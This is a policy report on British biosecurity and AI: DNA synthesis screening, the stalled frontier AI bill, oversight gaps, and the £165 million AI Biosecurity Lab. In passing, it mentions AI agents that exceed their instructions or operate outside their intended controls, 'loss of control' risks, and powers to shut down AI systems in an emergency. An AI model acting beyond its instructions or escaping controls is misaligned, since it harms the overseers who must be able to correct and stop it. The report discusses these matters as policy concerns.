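AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points out that human review costs more than the screening software, because a skilled person has to examine flagged or ambiguous sequences. A large supplier can spread that person's salary over many orders. If a reviewer costs £50,000 a year, the cost per order is 50p for a company with 100,000 orders a year and £50 for one with 1,000. A small company could hire an outside screening service, but would then have to trust that service with its customers' designs.

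Cost is also a good argument for requiring screening by law. Each supplier pays for its own screening while everybody shares the benefit, so a company that skips the checks can charge slightly less and deliver faster. According to NTI, the White House acknowledged in its new policy that responsible companies had been competing against others that skip safeguards. A legal requirement would remove the advantage companies gain by not screening.

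Hopkins lists regulatory capture as a risk, in which established companies might shape the rules to suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. Franz and colleagues are largely unpersuaded because the market is fragmented, cheap tools exist and regulators can tailor requirements to different kinds of business. They are probably right about software, but the danger seems greater if certification requires expensive audits. The government could reduce it by paying for the tests or charging small suppliers less.

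Customers worry about confidentiality. A DNA sequence can reveal what a company is developing months or years before it applies for a patent, and an academic may not want competitors to know about an experiment. DSIT asked suppliers to protect customers' identities and intellectual property, and suggested that manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers consider methods that screen an order without disclosing its contents. A law that required suppliers to keep records for longer, or let them compare their orders with other suppliers', might help catch more suspicious activity but would also put more trade secrets at risk of theft.

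The customer checks suit established institutions best. A university scientist has publications and a biosafety officer, but a new company may have neither, and an amateur biologist working in a shared laboratory may not even have a VAT number. These customers could lose access to ordinary materials if a nervous supplier refused anyone unfamiliar. The checks are also better at establishing who customers are than what they intend to do, since a VAT number is weak evidence that its owner can be trusted with a dangerous sequence. DSIT therefore combined them with questions about purpose.

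### Better checks

AI-designed sequences can weaken checks that look for similarity to known hazards, as The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* warns. Most proposed improvements therefore try to judge what a sequence might do as well as what it resembles. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published a study in *Science* on strengthening screening against AI tools that design proteins. One expert whose reaction the Science Media Centre collected thought that predicting which future synthetic proteins would be dangerous remained a significant challenge.

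Even better screening software needs regular testing, because it can fail unnoticed. Under the new American policy, officials will send realistic test orders to suppliers and probe their screening software. NTI wants those tests to include AI-designed sequences. The British guidance doesn't provide for such testing, although AISI already does something similar for chatbots by having its experts pose as attackers. Dstl or AISI could help design tests for DNA suppliers, and a voluntary trial could start before any law is passed.

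Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* suggests that suppliers should judge the sequence, the customer and the details of the order together. An unusual sequence may look harmless when a well-known vaccine laboratory orders it, but worrying when the order comes from a new customer with no apparent use for it. The article also proposes a central system to look for suspicious patterns across orders. This could be the most useful of these changes because no single supplier sees the whole market, but it would intensify the argument about privacy.

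AI might also reduce the time human reviewers spend on routine customer checks by gathering a scientist's publications and employment records for them. This would help small suppliers most. If suppliers let a model make the decision, however, a mistake could turn away an honest researcher or approve the wrong person, so suppliers would need to record the reasons for each decision and let customers appeal.

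*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. IFP, the American think tank that published the original plan, calls mandatory screening the first and most important step but only one part of the defence. Without published figures on uptake or test results, nobody outside government can say how far Britain is from either 2030 target.

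Sentinel Bio's staff write that technical advances have already forced them to change their strategy and that many current screening methods may need updating to deal with AI agents. They add that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it a lower priority. Because they support screening and fund work on it, they have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses, so British ministers should probably avoid writing today's methods into an Act. It would be safer for the Act to impose the duty to screen and leave the technical standard to regulations that ministers could update.

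Joshua and colleagues also know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They are extending their work to laboratories that carry out experiments for customers and to suppliers of other biological materials. They also want better ways to report signs of misuse to the police. Britain has an address for these reports, but the government has not published how many it receives or how quickly anyone acts on them.

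## Whether to make law for AI models, biological tools and data

Screening can catch a dangerous design only when somebody orders the DNA for it. A law on AI could apply earlier, to the models and data that help people produce the design. Labour promised part of such a law in 2024, but by early December 2026 ministers had not introduced a bill on frontier AI. They are considering rules for biological AI tools and genetic data separately, and more slowly.

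### From a promise to a lapsed draft

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July, ministers repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, but did not name a bill.

MPs already had reasons to doubt voluntary testing. In 2024 the Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that AISI could not get access to some models before release, although companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit to provide it. Computer Weekly quoted the committee's chair, Greg Clark, as saying the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

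That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding within a year. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the government as drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI. The institute, a think tank, saw many merits in relying on existing regulators but thought a more centralised approach might be necessary as general-purpose models improved.

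According to press reports in early 2025, ministers delayed the bill partly to align with the new Trump administration. By that summer, Kyle was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which pushed legislation back to 2026 at the earliest. A draft plan for compulsory testing before release then lapsed in 2026 without reaching Parliament.

Agreeing on an AI bill was hard partly because people wanted very different things from it. The manifesto described a narrow law for a few developers. Kyle's version would have brought in the dispute between AI companies and the creative industries. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer asked for a still wider "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused" law for creatives, consumers, innovators and investors. Each addition brought the bill more opponents as well as more supporters. A narrow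 bill would have covered most of what frontier developers needed to do for biosecurity, and would probably have been the easiest to pass.

On 16 July 2026 a peer asked the government about AI legislation. According to Westminster Brief's record, the minister replied that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill" and had AISI to help it understand what models could do.

### The October 2026 speech

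Kanishka Narayan set out the Burnham government's position at Imperial College London on 12 October. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but put more emphasis on expertise and institutions. He cited the factory inspectorate of 1833, saying that Parliament's earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little until the state appointed inspectors who could enforce them.

The example also supports the opposing argument. A new Act let the four original inspectors enter a mill without the owner's permission. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists but no right of entry, which is the reverse of the problem Parliament had to fix in 1833.

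*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on the same day, announced several more practical measures. The government would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software, after pilots found and addressed 1,352 of them across 18 departments. Officials were planning how to respond if AI agents caused serious harm. Ministers would also consider strengthening a cyber security bill already before the Lords.

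The statement's examples are deepfakes, sexual images, cyberattacks and AI agents that exceed their instructions, and it does not mention biology. The press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), came from the Cabinet Office, AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department, none of which is a health or biological defence body. The next day, the head of MI5 said that his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists using it to develop biological weapons.

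Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. They added little on biological threats, apart from Narayan's welcome confirmation that AISI had kept its access to the most powerful models before release and was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

That access had been in doubt. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the decision. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked with the companies and the US government for several weeks to retain access. He mentioned talks at the United Nations in New York and a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland.

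### The clause in the cyber security bill

The closest Britain has to a law on AI models is a clause that ministers added late to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules on computer networks for organisations that provide essential services, such as healthcare, energy and drinking water. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page shows that a Commons committee had amended the bill by 25 February 2026 and that it reached the Lords on 17 June. Ministers tabled the AI clause on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

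In a critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes the clause as very broad. On Smith's reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refused. A developer could fall under the rules if an energy company or data centre used its model, because the developer might then count as a critical supplier. The same could apply to developers of open-weight models.

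Telecompaper describes the purpose more narrowly, as helping the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them happening again. Both accounts may be right, since a clause can allow more than ministers currently plan to do. Ministers would settle the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry, so companies can't yet tell what the clause would require of them.

Biological misuse probably falls outside the clause. Narayan's statement described the aim as better protection against "AI cyber and loss of control risks" to essential services. A chatbot that helps someone troubleshoot a failed experiment doesn't disrupt a hospital's network or a power station. Ministers couldn't simply use the power for biosecurity either, because the courts expect the government to use a power for the purpose Parliament intended.

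The clause could still help a little, because hospitals need working computers to detect an outbreak, and specialists inspecting a model for cyber risks might find other dangerous abilities. Like AISI now, those specialists would know about a problem but have to ask the company to fix it.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed going further when the Bill was in the Commons. His amendment would have allowed ministers to take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an AI emergency. The text is in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A shutdown power would be much more useful against an AI agent attacking a network than against a biological threat, because by the time anyone noticed the threat, the attacker would already have the AI's advice.

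Smith's main complaint is that the clause would get too little scrutiny. It appeared at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. The complaint is fair, since a late amendment is a poor way to create broad powers over foreign companies. It also suggests that AI proposals can get too little scrutiny when a government has no AI bill and has to attach them to other legislation.

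### The G20 and a global code

Burnham would rather start with an international agreement. He told Labour's conference that he would put AI "centre stage" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and follow this with a "new global code" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). On 30 November he repeated his call for guardrails (ABC News, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*) and set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. Khan (2026) replied in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws", and noted that the government had still not committed to legislation.

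The biological threat is one of the better reasons for a global agreement, because a contagious virus made abroad could reach Britain regardless of British law. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the UK can use the G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China, both of which are G20 members.

But the G20 works by consensus and can't bind its members. Either country could block or weaken a code, and a code that both accepted would be another voluntary commitment. G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles in 2019, but that didn't require any company to test its models.

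The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a useful precedent. Britain helped to draft it and passed the Biological Weapons Act 1974 to implement it at home, so the international agreement led to a British law rather than replacing one. The convention also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on an enormous scale.

An agreement on AI would face the same difficulty, because governments would have to check what companies and other countries were doing. Narayan promised in October to explore whether Britain's expertise in computer hardware could help verify claims about AI systems. The research is worthwhile, but it seems unlikely to produce a working inspection system in time for a summit in 2027.

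Members of the Biological Weapons Convention will hold a review conference in 2027 as well. In July the UK government reported provisional agreement on most of the proposals to strengthen the treaty, with some disputes remaining. Ministers could raise AI at the conference too, with diplomats who already specialise in biological weapons.

### The committee's ten gaps

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended a much more forceful approach. Its 11 members come from three parties, and seven are Labour MPs. The committee wants an AI safety bill and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could stop a model. It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and made recommendations on each.

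The committee found that nobody has defined which risks are acceptable, a gap already evident in Narayan's January answer on thresholds. It also found that nobody, including AISI, can restrict or halt a model's release. Other gaps concern the independent checking of companies' safety claims, the control of models that companies use internally before release, liability, and whistleblower protection. The remaining gaps, which matter most for biology, concern access, evidence, incidents and irreversible releases.

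#### Access and evidence before release

A legal right of access would let the government test a model even if the developer, or the developer's government, did not want it to. The American request to companies in 2026 shows why this matters, but it also shows the limits of a British law, because a company given opposite instructions by the British and American governments would probably follow the American ones.

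With access alone, AISI has to find any danger itself in the weeks before a launch. A duty to produce safety evidence would put that job on the company, just as a drug company has to show regulators that its product is acceptably safe before selling it.

The comparison is hard to apply to biological misuse because a company could run a small trial, find no sign that its model helped novices and present this as evidence of safety. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. A law would therefore need to specify how large an effect a study must be able to rule out, or companies might find it easier to pass with weaker studies.

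#### Incident reporting

Anthropic chose to disclose its five worrying cases in September. Another company could find similar cases, close the accounts and tell nobody. A person with bad intentions might also divide questions among several companies, each of which would see only an innocent-looking part of the plan. If companies had to report serious cases to one body, that body could put the parts together.

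Deciding what to report is the hard part. Suppose that 30 million people in Britain use chatbots and that a company's monitoring wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them each year over biology questions. That would be 3,000 false reports a year. If 20 people are making serious attempts and the monitoring catches all of them, police would have to look into about 150 innocent people for each real suspect. Many of those innocent people would be biologists and students.

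These figures are invented, but they show why a useful duty would cover a small number of serious cases that staff had already reviewed. Near misses are almost the only biological incidents a government can safely learn from, so the cyber security bill could provide a model. Narayan said ministers were looking at how companies and others might identify and report near misses as well as actual harm.

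#### Releases that nobody can undo

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before releasing one than before launching an equally capable hosted model.

One way to do this would be a compulsory delay. A developer could offer a model through its own service for several months, watch how people misused it, and publish the parameters only if it found nothing alarming. The delay would annoy researchers, who value open models because they are cheap, private and easy to adapt, but society would lose much less than under a ban.

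The committee says that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, and most of these companies are beyond the reach of British law. A compulsory delay in Britain would mainly affect developers there. This gap is probably the most serious of the ten for biology and the one ministers can do least about alone.

#### A regulator separate from AISI

Aviation offers a good precedent for separating the tester from the regulator. In Britain, one body investigates air accidents to prevent more of them, and another regulates airlines. Pilots and companies may speak more openly to investigators who can't punish them. AI companies might likewise tell AISI more if another body decided on penalties.

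The disadvantage is that few people can do this work. A new regulator would either compete with AISI for staff or depend on AISI's results. If it depended on those results, companies might soon treat AISI as part of the regulator anyway.

The table compares what the government could do about a model that might help someone misuse biology.

| | Voluntary agreements | Cyber security clause | Committee's approach |
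|---|---|---|---|
| Test it before release | If the developer agrees | Possibly, but for cyber risks | Yes, by law |
| Learn about serious misuse | If the developer reports it | Probably only cyber incidents | Yes, by law |
| Stop its release in Britain | No | Probably not on biological grounds | Yes |
| Recall an open-weight model | No | No | No |

The committee accepts that no single law would be enough. It suggests five approaches that might have to be combined: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. Most biological misuse is already a crime, but a new offence could help in cases where someone with no ideological motive uses a chatbot to plan a mass killing. The committee can only make recommendations, and the government would normally reply by about mid-January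 2027.

### Biological AI tools need different rules

A law written for frontier companies would miss most biological AI tools. Lawmakers often define a powerful model by the number of calculations used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The largest version of Evo 2, a genome model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each letter, so Evo 2 would have taken about 2.2 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold.

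An American executive order of 2023 dealt with this by setting a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of these had to report to the government above 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. Evo 2 would have been well over the lower line. (Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out.)

Even the lower threshold would miss smaller tools. In the October study by AISI and SecureBio, AI agents rebuilt the protein design tool ProteinMPNN in 12 hours with one graphics processor. A fast processor could perform roughly 10²⁰ operations in that time, a thousandth of the American threshold for biology. A computing threshold low enough to cover tools like this would also cover many of the country's biology departments.

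A better rule would depend on what a tool can do and who needs it. Such a rule is harder to write, because the same ability can be valuable or dangerous. UKHSA, for example, uses AI tools to predict which strains of bird flu might jump to people. This gives health officials early warning, but a hostile user might want the same kind of prediction. A broad ban would take such tools away from people who defend against outbreaks.

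Controlled access is more promising. Developers would let verified scientists use a sensitive tool without releasing it to everyone. Google DeepMind showed that this is practical in 2024, when it released the parameters of AlphaFold 3 only to academics who applied for them, though it did so mainly to protect its commercial interests. But AI agents that can rebuild a tool from a published paper weaken such controls, and checking applications is a burden for a small university team.

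Ministers have more influence over biological tools than over chatbots. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and many other developers of biological tools work in universities that depend on public grants. UK Research and Innovation could make a risk assessment a condition of funding, and require a further review before publication for tools in a few sensitive categories. This would not need an Act of Parliament. It would not cover private companies or foreign researchers, but it would let the government learn which assessments were useful before writing them into law.

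The government's own plan is much less definite. In July it said it would "scope options to legislate", including to reduce dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities proportionately. That wording could cover both frontier models and specialised tools. But officials must first identify the options, and ministers must then choose one, consult on it and find parliamentary time. The Starmer government made this commitment six days before Burnham took over, and Narayan's October statement did not repeat it.

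### Genomic data

AI tools learn biology from data, so controlling a small amount of sensitive data might be easier than controlling every tool. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. This reduced what the model learned about those viruses without restricting who could use it.

British policy has so far concentrated on a different sort of data. In the year to July 2026 the government published guidance for major holders of UK genomic data on strengthening their safeguards. It promised to put the guidance into effect within 12 months, review how well it worked and decide whether to make it statutory. DSIT was responsible for this work, and DBIST probably is now.

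Britain has a lot of biological data to protect. UK Biobank, a research charity, holds the genomes and health records of about half a million volunteers. Such data helps researchers find the causes of disease, and it also attracts AI companies and foreign states.

Data protection law already treats people's genetic data as especially sensitive, and in 2025 the Information Commissioner fined 23andMe, an American genetic testing company, £2.31 million after a hack exposed British customers' information. A statutory version of the guidance would therefore add most if it dealt with national security. It might restrict which foreign organisations could use a dataset, or require holders to report suspicious requests.

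None of this would do much about a model designed to work with pathogens. The most relevant data describes viruses, bacteria and toxins, so nobody's privacy is at stake, and most of it is already public. Scientists have good reasons to share it. When the first genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 was posted online in January 2020, vaccine work could begin at once.

A sensible data rule would exempt published sequences and cover new experimental results that link particular genetic changes to greater danger. Only a small number of laboratories produce such results. These laboratories could share them with vetted users through a secure service, much as researchers now analyse UK Biobank data on a controlled platform. The government would have to write separate guidance for this, because rules for human genomic data would cover the wrong laboratories.

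### Partnerships between AI companies and genomic institutions

An AI company can benefit from a genomic institution's data without buying the institution. It can pay for a licence, provide computing power in exchange for access, or set up a joint research project. Ministers may already be able to intervene in some of these arrangements.

The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers examine assets such as valuable information and techniques. In July 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, even though no company was being sold. The government could also examine a licence to use a large genomic dataset, which could raise the same kind of concern.

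The power has limits. The parties don't have to notify ministers about asset deals, so officials might not hear of one. If the two sides only collaborate loosely, with the institution's own scientists running the analysis and sharing the results, the company might not gain enough control over anything for it to count as an acquisition. Ministers also have to find a risk to national security, which is difficult if the danger depends on what a future model learns.

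Blocking partnerships would also deprive genomic institutions of money and computing power they need, and might prevent AI companies from turning the institutions' data into medicines. Conditions would often be better than a ban. The institution could keep the data on its own computers, approve each use, exclude sensitive material and agree with the company in advance on how to test any resulting model. If the government made its guidance statutory, it could require such terms in every large partnership instead of intervening case by case.

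### Whether to act now or wait

Jonathan Reynolds made the government's most direct case for waiting in his December interview with the BBC. Constantin reported him as saying that a law on frontier AI was "not something any one country could pass". Taken literally, this is wrong, since the EU has passed such a law and California passed a narrower one in 2025. Reynolds' argument about power is more persuasive, because Britain has neither the EU's market of about 450 million people nor, like California, most of the leading developers.

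#### Losing access to models

Reynolds mainly fears that companies would withhold their newest models from Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

Britain and the EU differ by four releases in every 100, and the AI Act may account for only some of that gap, because Europe also has strict competition and privacy rules. The loss is modest if the delays are short, but it could be large if the missing models were the most capable, since British organisations need these to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers do. Smith gives the example of a flaw that OpenAI's tools helped to find in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites.

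The risk also depends heavily on what the law requires. A company that already gives AISI early access would lose little if Parliament made this compulsory, but it would have much more reason to stay away if a regulator could publish its secrets or delay a launch for months. US pressure is harder to plan for, because officials can't know whether the Trump administration, which has withdrawn its objection to voluntary testing, would accept a British law requiring it.

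#### Limited reach

Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports Reynolds' other argument, that a British law would have limited effect because companies develop frontier AI mainly in the United States and China. The committee agrees about where the companies are but still wants a law. Parliament can regulate foreign companies that serve British customers, as it did in the Online Safety Act.

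Reynolds's point is stronger, however, for biological threats. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population. If a regulator blocked a model here while people elsewhere kept using it, most potential attackers would be unaffected, and a virus they released could still reach Britain. Blocking a launch therefore protects the country less from an epidemic than from, say, fraud against British consumers.

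A company that fixes a problem AISI finds in testing will normally fix it for users everywhere, so the right to test a model is more valuable for biosecurity than the right to ban it. The power to ban would mostly be useful as a threat to persuade a reluctant company to fix the problem.

#### Innovation and trust

Ministers worry that new rules would discourage investment. The committee quotes estimates, based on OECD work, that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the British economy. It argues that Britain will gain these benefits only if people trust AI enough to use it.

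The £38 billion is an estimate of what AI could be worth, so neither side can treat it as the cost or benefit of a safety law. Nearly all British AI companies would fall outside a law that covered only the most capable models, because they build products with other companies' models. The threat to innovation is more serious for biological tools, where the developer may be three academics with a small grant. Paperwork that a large company could easily handle could end their project.

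#### Whether existing law is enough

Narayan cited copyright law at the Labour conference as a reason not to legislate. Breese reports that he called it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model in Britain because of that law, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the position. Copyright owners can bring civil claims against developers that copy their material without permission, but this is not a ban on developing models.

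Copyright is poorly suited to protecting against biological weapons in any case. It doesn't stop anyone in Britain from using a model trained abroad. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Developers also train biological tools mostly on genetic sequences and protein structures that scientists chose to share.

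#### Speed

A bill that named particular models or tests would be out of date by the time it became law. The committee accepts that regulation will have to become more flexible. Parliament usually deals with this problem by creating the duty in an act and letting ministers change the technical details through secondary legislation.

As the late clause in the cyber security bill illustrates, the more an Act leaves to ministers, the less MPs can know about what they are approving. Parliament could limit this problem by writing the purpose of ministers' powers into the Act, requiring ministers to consult before using them, and making the powers expire unless both Houses renew them.

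#### How much voluntary promises are worth

The voluntary system has worked better than its critics expected in 2024. Companies have let AISI test leading models and have fixed weaknesses it found. If the law compelled them to cooperate, some might become less helpful and have lawyers hand over the minimum, whereas their researchers now talk freely to AISI. This risk is the best argument for keeping the regulator separate from AISI.

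But voluntary access has now come into doubt twice, first when companies reportedly failed to provide it and then when the American government asked them not to. It is also least reliable where testing matters most, because a developer that is behind its rivals and short of money has more reason to refuse AISI than one that is confident in its safeguards. If such a developer refuses, ministers currently have no way to require access.

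A law limited to the biggest risks would deal with most of these objections. It could give AISI a right to test the most capable models, require developers to report serious biological misuse, and reserve the power to stop a release for cases where a company refused to act on the test results. Reynolds might still reject this because of the possible reaction in Washington, and outsiders can't easily judge how likely that reaction is.

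If ministers prefer to wait for the G20, they could publish a draft bill in the meantime. Companies, scientists and the American government could then object to specific wording, and Parliament could examine the bill without a deadline. Ministers rushed the 2001 security Act through Parliament after the attacks of 11 September. If a government had to pass its first AI law the same way after an engineered outbreak, it would have much less time to get the details right.

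## Spending on AI for biological defence

The government has responded to AI-enabled biological threats more quickly with spending than with legislation. On 24 October 2026 it announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative to improve the country's defences against disease. The initiative places no duties on AI developers, DNA suppliers or anyone else.

### Where the money goes

According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), £100 million of the £165 million will set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. The other £65 million is for disease surveillance and for vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures against "priority pathogens". AISI will receive a separate £120 million for its testing and research.

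Four AI companies are also contributing to the Lab, but what they have promised is not cash.

| Contribution | Value | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Government, for the Lab | £100 million | Public money |
| Government, for surveillance and countermeasures | £65 million | Public money |
| Government, for AISI (outside the initiative) | £120 million | Public money |
| OpenAI, for the Lab | £100 million | Computing power, model credits and access to its models |
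| Anthropic, for the Lab | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access to its models and technical support |
| Google DeepMind, for the Lab | No figure given | Joint research, and possibly access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a British company, for the Lab | No figure given | Biological AI models and expertise |

The Cabinet Office said the Lab had backing worth up to £300 million. Two-thirds of that is the estimated value of what OpenAI and Anthropic will supply.

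The Budget on 28 October left the biosecurity money unchanged. Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that the chancellor, John Healey, added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will look for AI agents operating outside their intended controls.

*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the government did not give a time period for the £100 million, which makes it hard to judge how generous the funding is. It would come to about £33 million a year over three years, or £10 million a year over ten. The £65 million also has to cover two expensive activities. Taking a single vaccine through late-stage trials can cost more than £65 million, so the money will probably achieve more in surveillance and early research than in finished products.

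### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The Lab will be an independent, non-profit organisation. Its mission covers all four pillars of the Biological Security Strategy, including prevention, but it will start with only two aims: detecting new threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

UKHSA, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and Dstl are partners in the wider initiative. The three were already working together through what the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes as government-owned and operated facilities. They have resources that a new AI organisation would struggle to get by itself, including secure laboratories, samples and staff who have dealt with outbreaks. The Lab would bring AI specialists, who are hard to recruit on civil service pay.

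The Lab will also work with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which decides whether a medicine can go on sale, to prepare for health emergencies and inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines. This could save time in a pandemic if the MHRA has already worked out what evidence it wants about such medicines.

Much of this is still only planned. Stan notes that the government did not name a director, a site or a start date, and it has not yet appointed the scientists who will advise the Lab.

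### From the first cases to a treatment

Suppose a new respiratory virus starts spreading in a British city. The first few steps of the response are the same whether the virus came from an animal or an attacker.

AI could help detect an outbreak by searching hospital records, genetic sequences and sewage results together for patterns that no single hospital would see, and sending anything worrying to the Biothreats Radar. Early detection is especially valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, starting the response 12 days earlier means facing an eighth as many cases. But AI can only analyse samples that people have collected, and scientists still have to check each alarm.

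Researchers then need to understand the virus and develop treatments or vaccines against it. AI can predict the shapes of its proteins in hours, suggest existing drugs that might work and propose new vaccines or antibodies. Better data would improve those suggestions. *UK to become world leader in drug discovery* describes the UK government's support for OpenBind, a project at the Diamond Light Source research facility that produces laboratory data for training drug-discovery models.

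Design, however, took up little of the time needed to get a COVID-19 vaccine authorised. Scientists published the virus's genome on about 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December. Even an instant design would have cut only a couple of days from the almost 11 months between the genome's publication and that authorisation.

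That example makes human designers look unusually good, because they could draw on years of research into related coronaviruses. With a less familiar virus, the first several designs might fail, and AI could save far more time by finding a good one sooner. It could also help rule out poor candidates before anyone spends weeks testing them on animals.

Human trials are harder to speed up. The body takes weeks to respond to a vaccine, and researchers have to watch for side effects and wait for volunteers to become infected. Pfizer's main trial enrolled more than 43,000 people, and its final analysis was based on 170 cases of COVID-19. AI could help by predicting where the disease will spread next, so that researchers can recruit volunteers there, and by preparing the documents that the MHRA needs.

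Nobody could run such a trial against an engineered virus that wasn't spreading anywhere. Researchers can't deliberately expose volunteers to a deadly disease, so regulators would have to rely on animal studies and on volunteers' immune responses. A country that wanted a vaccine ready before an attack would have to accept that weaker evidence.

Moderna's factory at Harwell in Oxfordshire can make up to 250 million vaccine doses a year in an emergency. Two doses for each of the UK's 69 million people would be 138 million doses, which would take more than six months to make at full capacity. AI might improve the yield or predict ingredient shortages, but a factory still needs equipment, materials and trained staff.

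The NHS then has to get the vaccine to people. It gave its first Covid-19 vaccine dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020, and Britain took more than seven months to offer every adult a dose. Software can plan deliveries and appointments, but it can't give injections or persuade someone who distrusts the vaccine.

OpenAI wants governments to use its models for biological defence, but its action plan *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) states that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems as well as models.

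AI may therefore be most useful before an outbreak. Researchers could use it to design vaccines against whole families of viruses, then put the best candidates through early trials and keep them ready to adapt. In an emergency, they would start with some of the design and testing already done. The priority pathogens funding could pay for some of this work.

Physical capacity takes much longer to build than software. The government announced its £1 billion Weybridge centre for animal and plant health in Defra's *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment* (2025). According to the magazine Entrepreneur, main building work will begin in 2027 and the centre will be fully operational by 2033/34. Temporary laboratories will open in 2027 and 2028 to keep essential work going.

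### Masks, sensors and the Biosecurity Frontiers competition

The government is also looking for defences that don't depend on a vaccine. In its Biosecurity Frontiers competition, the UK government (2026) invited proposals for detecting and monitoring biological threats, for using AI to develop diagnostics and medicines, and for protective equipment.

The first area includes sensors that work outside a laboratory and ways to trace a pathogen's origin. The second concentrates on UKHSA's priority pathogens and new threats. The third includes masks that are cheaper or fit more people, and machines that could work in contaminated places.

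Entrants have to advance their inventions on a nine-point scale of technology readiness. Level 4 means roughly that an invention works in a laboratory, and level 9 means that people have used it successfully in practice. The competition takes sensors and protective equipment no further than level 6 (a prototype tested in realistic conditions), and medicines and diagnostics no further than level 7. A hospital or government department would therefore still have to pay to finish and buy a promising mask developed through the competition.

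Protective equipment gets less attention than AI-designed vaccines, but could matter more in the first weeks. The government aims to develop vaccines and treatments within 100 days. If cases doubled every five days, they would double 20 times in that period, from one case to about a million. A real outbreak would slow down as people changed their behaviour, but they would still need protection while they waited. A good mask works from the first day against any airborne virus, even an unidentified one.

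### Depending on companies that the government tests

AISI tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous biological capabilities, and the government has accepted large contributions from both companies for biological defence. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* notes that both have repeatedly warned about AI-driven bioweapons. A critic could argue that the companies are supplying the defence against a danger their own products increase.

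The more practical worry is that ministers might hesitate to criticise or regulate a company if the Lab's work relied on its goodwill. They already fear losing early access to American models. Depending on companies for the Lab's work as well would give those companies more influence over ministers, even if none ever made a threat.

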